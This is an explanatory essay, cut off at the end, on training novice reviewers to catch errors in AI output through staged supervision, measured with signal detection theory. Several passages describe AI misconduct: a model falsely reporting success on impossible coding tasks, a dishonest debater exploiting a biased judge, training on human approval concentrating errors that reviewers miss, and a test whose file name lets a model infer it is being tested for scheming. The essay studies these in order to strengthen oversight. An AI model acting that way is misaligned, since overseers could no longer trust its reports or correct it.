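# Training novice reviewers to catch errors in AI output through graded, supervised exposure

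## Who checks AI output, and why their training is in question

An overseer of an AI system, also called a reviewer, checks the system's output and can accept, correct or reject it. Reviewers rate answers used to train chatbots, sign off software-drafted documents, attack models before release to find their weak points, and audit systems already in use. They all have to notice mistakes, which has become harder as models have overtaken many of the people who check them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, reports that human experts with PhDs score roughly 65% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model of 2026 scores roughly 94%.

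We don't yet know whether novices can learn to catch errors in AI output, or how to teach them. One possible approach is graded exposure, in which novices start with easy cases under close supervision and move in steps to hard cases alone. This proposal draws on several fields that train people for other work, but no trials have tested it.

### What reviewers have to notice

Raters compare or score a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments as a training signal, so the model learns from raters' mistakes. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists possible sources of systematic error in that signal, including raters' limited attention, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and prior beliefs. Raters have to notice when the more appealing of two answers is the worse one.

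Professionals who check AI drafts usually know their subject well, and have to spot where a draft departs from the facts. Doctors are an early example. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The software helped to produce 7,545 notes, and the physicians assessed 356 of them for four kinds of error: material that should not be there, omissions, invented material, and bias. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed a similar kind of draft, notes made by speech recognition. But it also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

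Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and then have to recognise the misbehaviour, which they may miss if a harmful answer comes in harmless-looking prose. Auditors examine a system or the records of what it did, and AISI expects that many will face unfamiliar code and a stream of activity in which almost everything is fine.

### Why a mistake can be hard to see

A subtle error is a mistake that looks plausible and that a reviewer would accept without a specific check or specific knowledge. Suppose an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own, and saves the file as `scheming_test.py`. The code runs and the scenarios make sense. But if the model under test can see the file name, it has a strong hint about what the test is for, and its good behaviour is then only weak evidence that it isn't scheming. Renaming the file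 would take a second, but a reviewer who is looking for the slips that human programmers make has no particular reason to check the name.

The example comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses it to illustrate "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human errors, so a reviewer's experience of human work is a poor guide to them. The paper also raises a problem of selection. Developers train models on human approval, which pushes the models away from errors that people catch but leaves alone or even rewards the errors they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

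Bowkis and colleagues support this claim with argument rather than measurement, and they apply it only to AI-generated research on AI safety. They also grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Some are blatant. GPT-5.5, one model they cite, falsely reported success in 29% of samples on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Still, if the selection argument is even partly right, a course built on last year's mistakes would prepare people for mistakes that developers have since trained away.

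A model can mislead people without intending to deceive them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from whichever answers people call best. Such a system can give answers that sound right but contain unnoticed errors, because those answers scored well.

Reviewers' own biases can also lead them to miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Ignorance does not explain it. *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts without cross-checking, with error rates of around 55% even when information that would have exposed the fault was available. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The two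 biases can conflict when a machine contradicts a reviewer's firm opinion. When the machine agrees with the reviewer, they reinforce each other, and the reviewer does little to challenge a wrong answer.

Researchers have mostly tried to make AI output easier to check, rather than train people to check it better. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. These methods usually turn a question that a person cannot judge into easier ones that they can, for instance by giving the person an AI assistant. But every version still involves a person, so it depends on how well that person judges.

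### Irving and Askell's questions about judges

Irving and Askell's paper on that dependence called on social scientists to study the human side of AI safety by experiment. Its main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A person, the judge, reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and that an honest debater can show the judge where a dishonest one went wrong.

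Debate could also go badly if the judge has strong confirmation bias. Such a judge might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it is misleading, and a debater trained to win would learn to exploit this. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier, which makes strong judges stronger by exposing their biases and giving them extra reasoning, but magnifies the faults of weak ones. If they are right, debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

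They offer the threshold only as an intuition. The zone in between might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The idea is still worth taking seriously because of its implications for training. Raising a judge from just below the threshold to just above it would make a harmful procedure useful, while the same improvement further down would have almost no effect. And if the threshold varies by question, a judge could pass a training course and still fall below it at work.

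Nobody knew in 2019 on which side people stood, and Irving and Askell set out what experiments would have to find out. Four of their questions bear directly on training:

- How good are people by default? Take someone at random and give them no training. They might fall for fallacious reasoning, in which case the AI learns to use it.
- Can anyone pick out the good judges? Possible filters include comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Good filters may not exist, though, and a bad one could bring in a bias of its own.
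- Does the ability carry over from one domain to another? Expertise often fails to. Irving and Askell thought that skill at weighing arguments might transfer where knowledge does not, and they needed it to, since the point of the exercise is to judge questions that nobody has yet been able to check.
- Can people learn it? They list peer review, practice, debiasing, argument mapping (drawing out the structure of an argument), expert panels and tournaments, without claiming to know which works.

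Their optimism came from forecasting, where some amateurs had proved unusually accurate and brief training had produced lasting gains. By analogy, they hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges", people reliable enough that the outcome of a debate they judged could be trusted. They saw that the analogy was imperfect because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, while the questions people most want to put to a powerful AI have no answer key. They proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, and working up from there.

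Ability was not the only thing that mattered. In one of their own informal trials, two people debated a point of theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar as the honest one. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and so never cleared it up. For the second trial, they changed the set-up so that the judge could ask questions throughout. It is not obvious that any amount of training in scepticism would have solved the same problem.

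Later work seems to have favoured this kind of repair. AISI's agenda lists eight research problems inspired by the 2019 paper, and nearly all concern how to arrange raters: whether to weight their answers by confidence, pool their answers, let them confer, or give them AI help. Only one is about whether people can learn something, namely how much time to spend on each decision.

### When experienced graders became overseers

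*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), a small study, gives some idea of how people oversee AI when no one has taught them how. The researchers ran workshops with twelve people in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology. All twelve had graded student work before. Almost none had used AI to do it, so they were new to overseeing AI but not to grading.

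Each participant got a sample solution and two exercises with 41 student answers apiece, which OpenAI's o4-mini model had already marked. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers also asked them to think about how they would approach such a job in future. Most of them started grading the answers themselves, working out their own mark for each one and comparing it with the AI's. This happened in all four groups. Afterwards they called it inefficient and frustrating. One psychologist blamed the layout of the answers, saying, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams."

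After reflecting, the groups made better plans, such as looking first at answers with zero or full marks, or at students whom the AI had just failed. Two groups also removed the accept-or-reject decision for each test from their paper prototypes, because it encouraged people to re-mark everything. One of the two separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants thought they would have made the shift more easily if they had known more about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

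The study is about interface design. It reports themes from discussions and does not count how many marking errors anyone caught, so it is not evidence that re-grading catches fewer of them. (For a handful of answers, re-grading is probably the best check.) It does show that knowing how to do a task is not enough to know how to oversee it, which involves deciding which cases to open, how long to spend and when to stop. A course could teach these decisions. Faas and colleagues also found a motive that a course would have to take into account. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away from students, while another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, found the work more rewarding.

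All twelve could grade, so redoing the task was at least possible here. A reviewer with less knowledge than the model does not have that option. The World Economic Forum piece argues that even experts may lose the ability to redo the task, because people stay competent by doing the work, which the AI now does. Its hypothetical example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing missing clauses. The piece gives no data on how fast this happens. It recommends regular practice without the AI, modeled on the requirement that pilots sometimes fly without autopilot. A newcomer who has only ever reviewed AI output would have no such skill to maintain.

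### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's site, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under *Article 26*, on the same site, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts an adequate level of AI literacy as part of that competence. Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 2026 and available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, kept the wording of both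 articles but postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. It also softened the separate duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must support its development among staff but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Neither article specifies how to train an overseer or how to find out whether the training worked. Technical standards might eventually add that detail, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

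### What graded exposure would consist of

Graded exposure is training in which reviewers take on harder cases, more capable models and more independence in steps as they show skill. The stakes can rise too. Trainees move up when they have shown that they can catch errors at their current level, rather than after a set period.

The most obvious way to make the training harder is to use subtler errors. A trainee might begin with a wrong date or a sum that doesn't add up, move on to a citation that exists but does not support the claim, and eventually face omissions and errors like the file name. Using a more capable model adds a different kind of difficulty. Trainees can check most of a weak model's answers from their own knowledge, but they need other methods for a stronger model's, such as testing a consequence of the answer or asking for a source. A stronger model may also make fewer mistakes,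 and it is hard to stay alert for rare errors.

Stakes can start at zero, with practice material that nobody will use, and then rise through live work in which a missed error is easy to fix. The trainee can also gain independence gradually. A supervisor might re-check every verdict at first, later a sample, and eventually only the cases that the trainee chooses to pass on.

A training programme need not change all of these at once. If the model, the errors and the supervision all change just before a trainee suddenly starts missing errors, nobody can tell which change was responsible. It may also be sensible to bring the supervisor back whenever the model gets stronger, even for a reviewer who had been working alone.

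Handing over responsibility in stages comes from clinical education, while the work on planted errors, the order of practice and calibration (the match between how sure people are and how often they are right) comes largely from other kinds of training. Evidence for one part of the method therefore doesn't show that the whole works, and success with human errors or older machines may not carry over to current models. The capability step looks the weakest, because training requires cases with known answers, and reviewers of the strongest systems will meet cases that nobody can answer.

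## How to measure whether a reviewer catches errors

In graded exposure, trainees move up a level once they can catch errors at their current one, so the trainer needs a way to measure whether they can. Counting the errors a trainee catches is not enough, because a trainee who flags every output will catch every error.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A reviewer can flag a wrong output (a catch) or accept it (a miss), and can flag a correct output (a false alarm) or accept it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

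A reviewer who flags a wrong output may not have found the mistake, since they might have objected to a sentence that was fine. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o came close to the best AI models at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but fell well behind them at identifying the flaw. People might show the same gap, so a test for trainees should ask them to point to the error.

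### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how readily they flag. It assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but there is overlap, which the theory pictures as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Both come from the two rates:

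d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reviewer is quick to. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so analysts usually replace it with a slightly less extreme one.)

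Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) provide an example in *EduPanel*. Their AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed 26 of these planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the scores that were right.

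Since z(44%) is about −0.15 and z(10%) is about −1.28, d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or 1.13, and c is half of 1.43, or about 0.72. The experts did much better than chance, but they were reluctant to object.

Suppose a course only tells them that AI is often wrong. They see no more in the videos than before, so d′ stays at 1.13, but they become readier to flag and c falls to 0. From these values, we can calculate a catch rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. Anyone who looked only at the catch rate would think the course was a success. A course that taught people to see more could have raised the catch rate to 71% while keeping false alarms at 10%, which would have raised d′ to about 1.8.

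The figures for the experts are approximate. They pool twelve people, and one researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were right. But the basic result held under four other ways of deciding, and the bell-curve model fits reasonably well. A d′ of 1.13 implies that a planted error should get a lower agreement rating than a correct score about 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues found 77%. (Ratings have other uses too. The Brier score, for instance, grades stated probabilities against what turned out to be true.)

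Training can improve d′. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from photographs. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by 0.12, a change small enough to be due to chance. The analysts seem to have become better at distinguishing the images, rather than just more suspicious of them.

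### Why accepting everything can look good

Planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores in the EduPanel analysis. Errors may be much rarer at work. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the experts' detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the experts will catch about 9 of the 20 errors and raise about 98 false alarms. The table compares the experts with the two imaginary courses and with a reviewer who accepts everything.

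| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in Dong and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9 | 98 | 89% |
| Same skill, more suspicion | 71% | 29% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 14 | 280 | 71% |
| More skill, same false-alarm rate | 71% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 14 | 98 | 90% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | – | – | 0 | 0 | 98% |

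The last row is the deference baseline, the accuracy a reviewer would get by accepting every answer the model gives. If the model is right 75% of the time, accepting everything scores 75% and catches no errors. With the same model, the experts' rates would score 78.5% (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.44). That is only 3.5 points better than not reviewing at all, though 78.5% may sound respectable when reported without the baseline.

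As models improve, a reviewer finds it harder to beat the baseline of accepting every output. The reviewer is more accurate than the baseline only if the share of wrong outputs times the catch rate is greater than the share of correct outputs times the false-alarm rate. With a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the model must be wrong more than about 19% of the time. Any experiment in which people judge a capable model's outputs needs a comparison with this baseline.

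It doesn't follow that people should stop reviewing good models. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and they rarely are. In the example, the experts raise about 11 false alarms for each catch, so their work pays if a missed error costs more than 11 times as much as a false alarm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends reporting a break-even price of this kind and leaving readers to compare it with their own stakes. (Lijo's version is the cost of an undetected error at which an AI tool stops saving time overall.)

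### When errors are rare

Reviewers probably behave differently when errors are rare, which the calculation of 98 false alarms and 9 catches doesn't account for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets missed 7% of them when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

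The low-prevalence effect also appears in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so that half of what they read showed cancer, and missed 12%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

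The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, c rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while the average change in d′ was small enough to be chance. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. The mammogram study fits this explanation less well. False alarms were lower in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%) and c was higher (0.16 against −0.28), but d′ was also lower (1.37 against 1.79). I would not read much into that difference in d′, because the study had only 50 cancers and the two settings differed in much more than prevalence.

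Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after each search whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. This complicates matters for trainers, who have good reasons to give feedback.

How often each kind of error appears may matter more than the overall error rate. In a search game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who sees wrong dates every week could still miss a file name that reveals a test's purpose.

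Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer when they could correct a hasty answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute these misses mainly to drifting attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also raised false alarms.

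Expectations can also change how much a reviewer checks. Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected every error whose source it looked up. The reviewer was not a person, but the experiment is a good reason to record which sources trainees open as well as what they decide.

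All the human experiments used visual search, and reading a contract or a proof is slower and more deliberate, so their numbers should not be applied directly to that kind of review. Still, a trainee who passes a test in which half of the outputs are wrong may well catch a smaller share of the errors at work, where errors are rarer. A test with a realistic error rate has to be long. At 2%, it needs 1,500 outputs to include 30 errors.

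### Planted errors and natural errors

Trainers plant errors so that they know where the errors are. Someone first has to find natural errors, the ones a model makes unprompted, and there may be hardly any. Lijo planned to check results from planted errors against results from natural ones, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

The danger with planted errors is that they are easier to catch than real ones. As evidence, Lijo cites *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), in which five AI models reviewed 100 pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix changes from open-source projects. Each model received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of reported bugs that were genuine. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

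That drop probably exaggerates the difference. The real changes were much longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5, and a program located the bugs by the lines that each fix had altered, so it may have counted tidying as bugs. On a separate set of 50 real changes, with reference comments that people had curated, the same model scored 0.364, far below 0.847 but also far above 0.066. The reviewers were AI models, so the size of the gap for people remains unknown.

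The way researchers choose planted errors can also make a test easier. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video, without outside knowledge. That makes the test fair, but it leaves out an important kind of mistake. One of their videos placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation when they first scored it.

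FindTheFlaws offers material of both kinds in five datasets of questions with long worked answers. Experts have checked the reasoning and, for most of the flawed answers, recorded what is wrong.

| Dataset | Material | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions answered by GPT-4 | Natural errors, on questions chosen so that 80% of the answers were wrong |
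| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Models argued for both answers to each question, and experts marked the faulty sentences |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | A model drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them to make them more convincing |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, from mathematics to finance | A model inserted an error at a known step |
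| Python650 | 648 programming problems | A model inserted bugs into half of the solutions, and the researchers kept bugs that it then failed to spot |

The medical set shows that natural errors can get past experts who have plenty of time. Clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On the 222 questions the researchers considered reliable, a single clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. These rates are close to those in the EduPanel study, surely by coincidence. The questions were unusually hard, and clinicians often disagreed with the official answers, so some of the misses may be legitimate differences of opinion.

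Recchia and colleagues warn that their mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce. The datasets also rely on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose mistakes may not resemble those of current models. A sensible compromise is to use planted errors for most practice and testing, and keep a smaller set of recent natural errors to check whether the skill carries over to them.

### How many errors a promotion decision needs

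Suppose that a trainee catches 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 74% to 97%. For a proportion p observed on n items, its two ends are

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

So this trainee might miss anywhere from one error in thirty to one in four. If promotion requires good evidence that the true catch rate is above 80%, a trainee who scores 90% must have been tested on about 62 errors. For a threshold of 85%, the number rises to about 200. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on a separate sample of correct outputs. If the trainee wrongly flags 3 out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

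A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 errors could still have a miss rate of almost 10%. Lijo uses a rule of thumb for certifying that AI drafts need no checking, which is that showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q drafts in a row without an error. The same rule applies to a reviewer's misses, so showing that the miss rate is below 2% takes about 150 catches in a row.

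Retakes make a short test even weaker. A trainee whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 12% chance of catching at least 27 of 30 errors. With five attempts on fresh items, the chance of passing at least once is nearly 50%, even if the trainee learns nothing between attempts.

Trainees who pass a test have scores that overstate their ability on average, because luck helped some of them pass. Lijo gives an example with tasks instead of people. Every task has a true success rate of 80%, and a tester labels a task reliable if it succeeds in at least nine of ten trials. About 38% of the tasks earn the label, and their average score is 93%. A supervisor who promotes trainees based on one test should therefore use a second to estimate their ability. The second test could use cases with known answers slipped into live work, which Evans and colleagues suggested as a routine audit in breast screening.

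### What a fair test of training requires

A fair test randomly assigns people to a trained or an untrained group. If people choose for themselves, the more motivated or more able ones may sign up for the training. Without an untrained group, nobody can separate the effect of the training from the effect of practice on the test.

Kamali and colleagues divided their images into two sets and randomly chose which set each analyst would see before the lesson, to compare results on the same images with and without training. But all 32 analysts took the lesson. Without an untrained group, the researchers couldn't tell whether some of the improvement came from judging the first 40 images.

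Their headline result, a gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy, also looks too high. It is the interaction term in their regression, and in this design that term reflects how much easier one set of images was than the other. If we compare each set with itself, the same regression implies gains of about 6 points on one set and 5 on the other. Most of this improvement came from AI-generated images, although the paper attributes it to the real ones. The figures for d′ and c do not depend on the interaction term.

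The test has to use errors that did not appear in the course. Five of the images in the analysts' second test had also appeared in the lesson, though the result held when the researchers left them out. Only new kinds of error can show that trainees learned to check, because they can catch new examples of familiar errors by recognizing the pattern.

Researchers also need to report both error rates. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5 points. Reporting only the results for AI-generated faces would have hidden the drop in accuracy on real ones.

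Both groups should have the same time and the same information about the model. Partway through the medical part of FindTheFlaws, the researchers began telling clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' stayed at about 54%. The questions changed at the same point, so the warning may not have caused the rise. Still, if only the trained group were warned, any effect of the warning could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

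The number of trainees matters as well as the number of judgments, because even a thousand verdicts from a handful of trainees are evidence about only those few people. In a simulation by Lijo, 16 workers did 15 tasks each, and the tool being tested helped some workers more than others. Intervals calculated without accounting for which worker did each task should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 88% of the time.

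Finally, reviewers need to take the test again weeks or months after the course. The intelligence analysts took their second test straight after the lesson, within a single 90-minute session, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would remember at work. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which found that the tips improved Americans' discernment by 26.5% but that the improvement did not last.

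## How clinical training hands over responsibility in stages

A test can measure how many errors a trainee catches, but someone still has to decide what the trainee may do alone. Hospitals make this decision about junior doctors every day, and since 2005 medical educators have been developing a formal way to make it, based on the entrustable professional activity (EPA). An EPA is a unit of clinical work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee who has shown they can do it unsupervised.

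### From a task to a level of supervision

Educators begin by defining the task. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2021) compares such an activity, or EPA, to an item in a job description, such as "managing patients with cataract". Knowledge and communication skills don't qualify, because they are qualities of a person. An EPA must also make a real contribution to care that nobody needs to check again. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a double check is performing a very small EPA. A medical student who ranks possible diagnoses for a supervisor to verify before anyone acts is only doing an exercise, even if the ranking is excellent.

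A full description has eight parts: a title, what the task includes and excludes, what can go wrong, which areas of competence matter most, what the trainee must know and have done, what evidence will support the decision, which level of supervision to expect at each stage of training, and how long the trust lasts without practice. Ten Cate and Taylor included the part on what can go wrong because assessors tend to think about what a decision means for the trainee and forget about future patients.

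Supervisors then collect evidence by watching the trainee work, discussing cases and reviewing results. In one kind of discussion, they check whether the trainee knows what to do, has the background knowledge, understands the risks, and has a plan for unusual cases. For the last of these, Ten Cate and Taylor suggest simply asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

No single number of observations suits every task. At the medical school in Utrecht, students need two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations for most of the smaller EPAs. Colonoscopy takes far more practice. The usual rule was 140 supervised procedures, but a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite found that trainees needed 500 before all of them reached a 90% success rate. Ten Cate and Taylor still warn against turning such numbers into a formula, because they have seen committees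 do so in ways that harmed learning and led to worse decisions.

The decision itself is about how much supervision the trainee needs next time. The standard scale has five levels:

1. The trainee is present and observes.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task with no supervisor in the room, but one is quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
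5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

Some programmes divide the levels further. Taiwan's scheme for radiation technologists, described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, splits level 3 by whether the supervisor checks everything, key items, or key items only if needed.

Supervisors make two kinds of entrustment decision. An ad hoc decision covers one occasion, as when a supervisor sends a trainee to admit a patient tonight and plans to review the case in the morning. A formal or "summative" decision covers all such patients from now on. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* likens a summative decision to a licence to practise restricted to one EPA, and notes that a team typically bases it on many pieces of evidence.

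Ten Cate and Taylor also recommend that formal trust for each EPA expire once the person has gone a set time without practising it, which might be weeks or years. Trainees may also need supervision again when they move to a harder setting, as when an obstetric trainee who delivers babies unsupervised in a general hospital moves to a specialist centre where every case is complex. The guide doesn't set out a procedure for withdrawing trust from someone whose work gets worse.

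### What supervisors weigh besides skill

A supervisor who leaves the room depends on the trainee to report what happened. *Entrustment as Assessment* (Ten Cate, 2016) therefore lists four conditions for trust: ability, integrity (including honesty about mistakes), reliability, and humility (including knowing when to ask for help). A slightly less skilled trainee who asks for help at the right moment may be safer to leave alone than a more skilled one who doesn't.

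Asking for help can count against a trainee, though. *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* (Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. These supervisors became wary of trainees who were overconfident or did not recognise how serious a case was. But one also began to doubt a fourth-year trainee who asked what seemed like a second-year question. The doubt was reasonable, since the question revealed a gap in knowledge, but doubting trainees for such questions may also teach them not to ask.

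The same lesson could apply to people learning to review AI output. If referring a difficult answer to a supervisor lowers a trainee's score as much as a wrong verdict does, the trainee has an incentive to guess. Supervisors could record referrals separately and check whether the trainee had what they needed to settle the case alone.

### Whether closer or looser supervision changes patient outcomes

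Researchers have seldom linked doctors' training to patient outcomes. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* cites a 2001 count in which only 0.7% of articles in leading medical education journals used patient outcomes to measure performance.

A randomised trial offers some direct evidence. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) studied 22 senior doctors on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital for nine months. Each doctor worked under two arrangements in random order, either joining the trainees' rounds of patients already in hospital or staying off those rounds but remaining available. Under both arrangements, the senior doctors directly supervised the care of new admissions.

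There were 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision. This difference of about 15% could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so the trial leaves open whether closer supervision prevents a useful number of errors. The drawbacks for trainees were clearer. First-year trainees spoke for 55 minutes when a senior doctor joined the round and 64 minutes otherwise, and 58% of more senior trainees felt autonomous under closer supervision, compared with 97% under standard supervision. The senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they were present, which is a reason to be careful with supervisors' impressions of what their supervision achieves.

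Two weaker studies also found little harm in moderate independence. In *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, a Los Angeles hospital reduced the number of trainees per senior doctor from five to two or three. Trainees and senior doctors preferred the smaller teams, but deaths, readmissions and length of stay did not differ. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* used past records from three hospitals in Taiwan. Patients did no worse when trainees worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes than for less than 30. Beyond 120 minutes, more patients came back within three days. But senior doctors gave trainees less freedom with some kinds of patient, so the groups may have differed from the start.

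All three studies varied the amount of supervision, but none tested staging by comparing trainees who gained independence in steps with trainees who gained it in some other way. Even Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, a chapter in a textbook on EPAs, write only that entrusting trainees who are ready "could" improve patient safety. The case for intermediate steps rests largely on the problems caused by too much or too little supervision. According to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of earlier research, supervisors who micromanage leave trainees unprepared for independent work, while those who barely supervise leave them overwhelmed and make their work unsafe. The five levels are therefore a sensible way to organise reviewers' training, but nobody has shown that they reduce errors.

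### How the decisions go in practice

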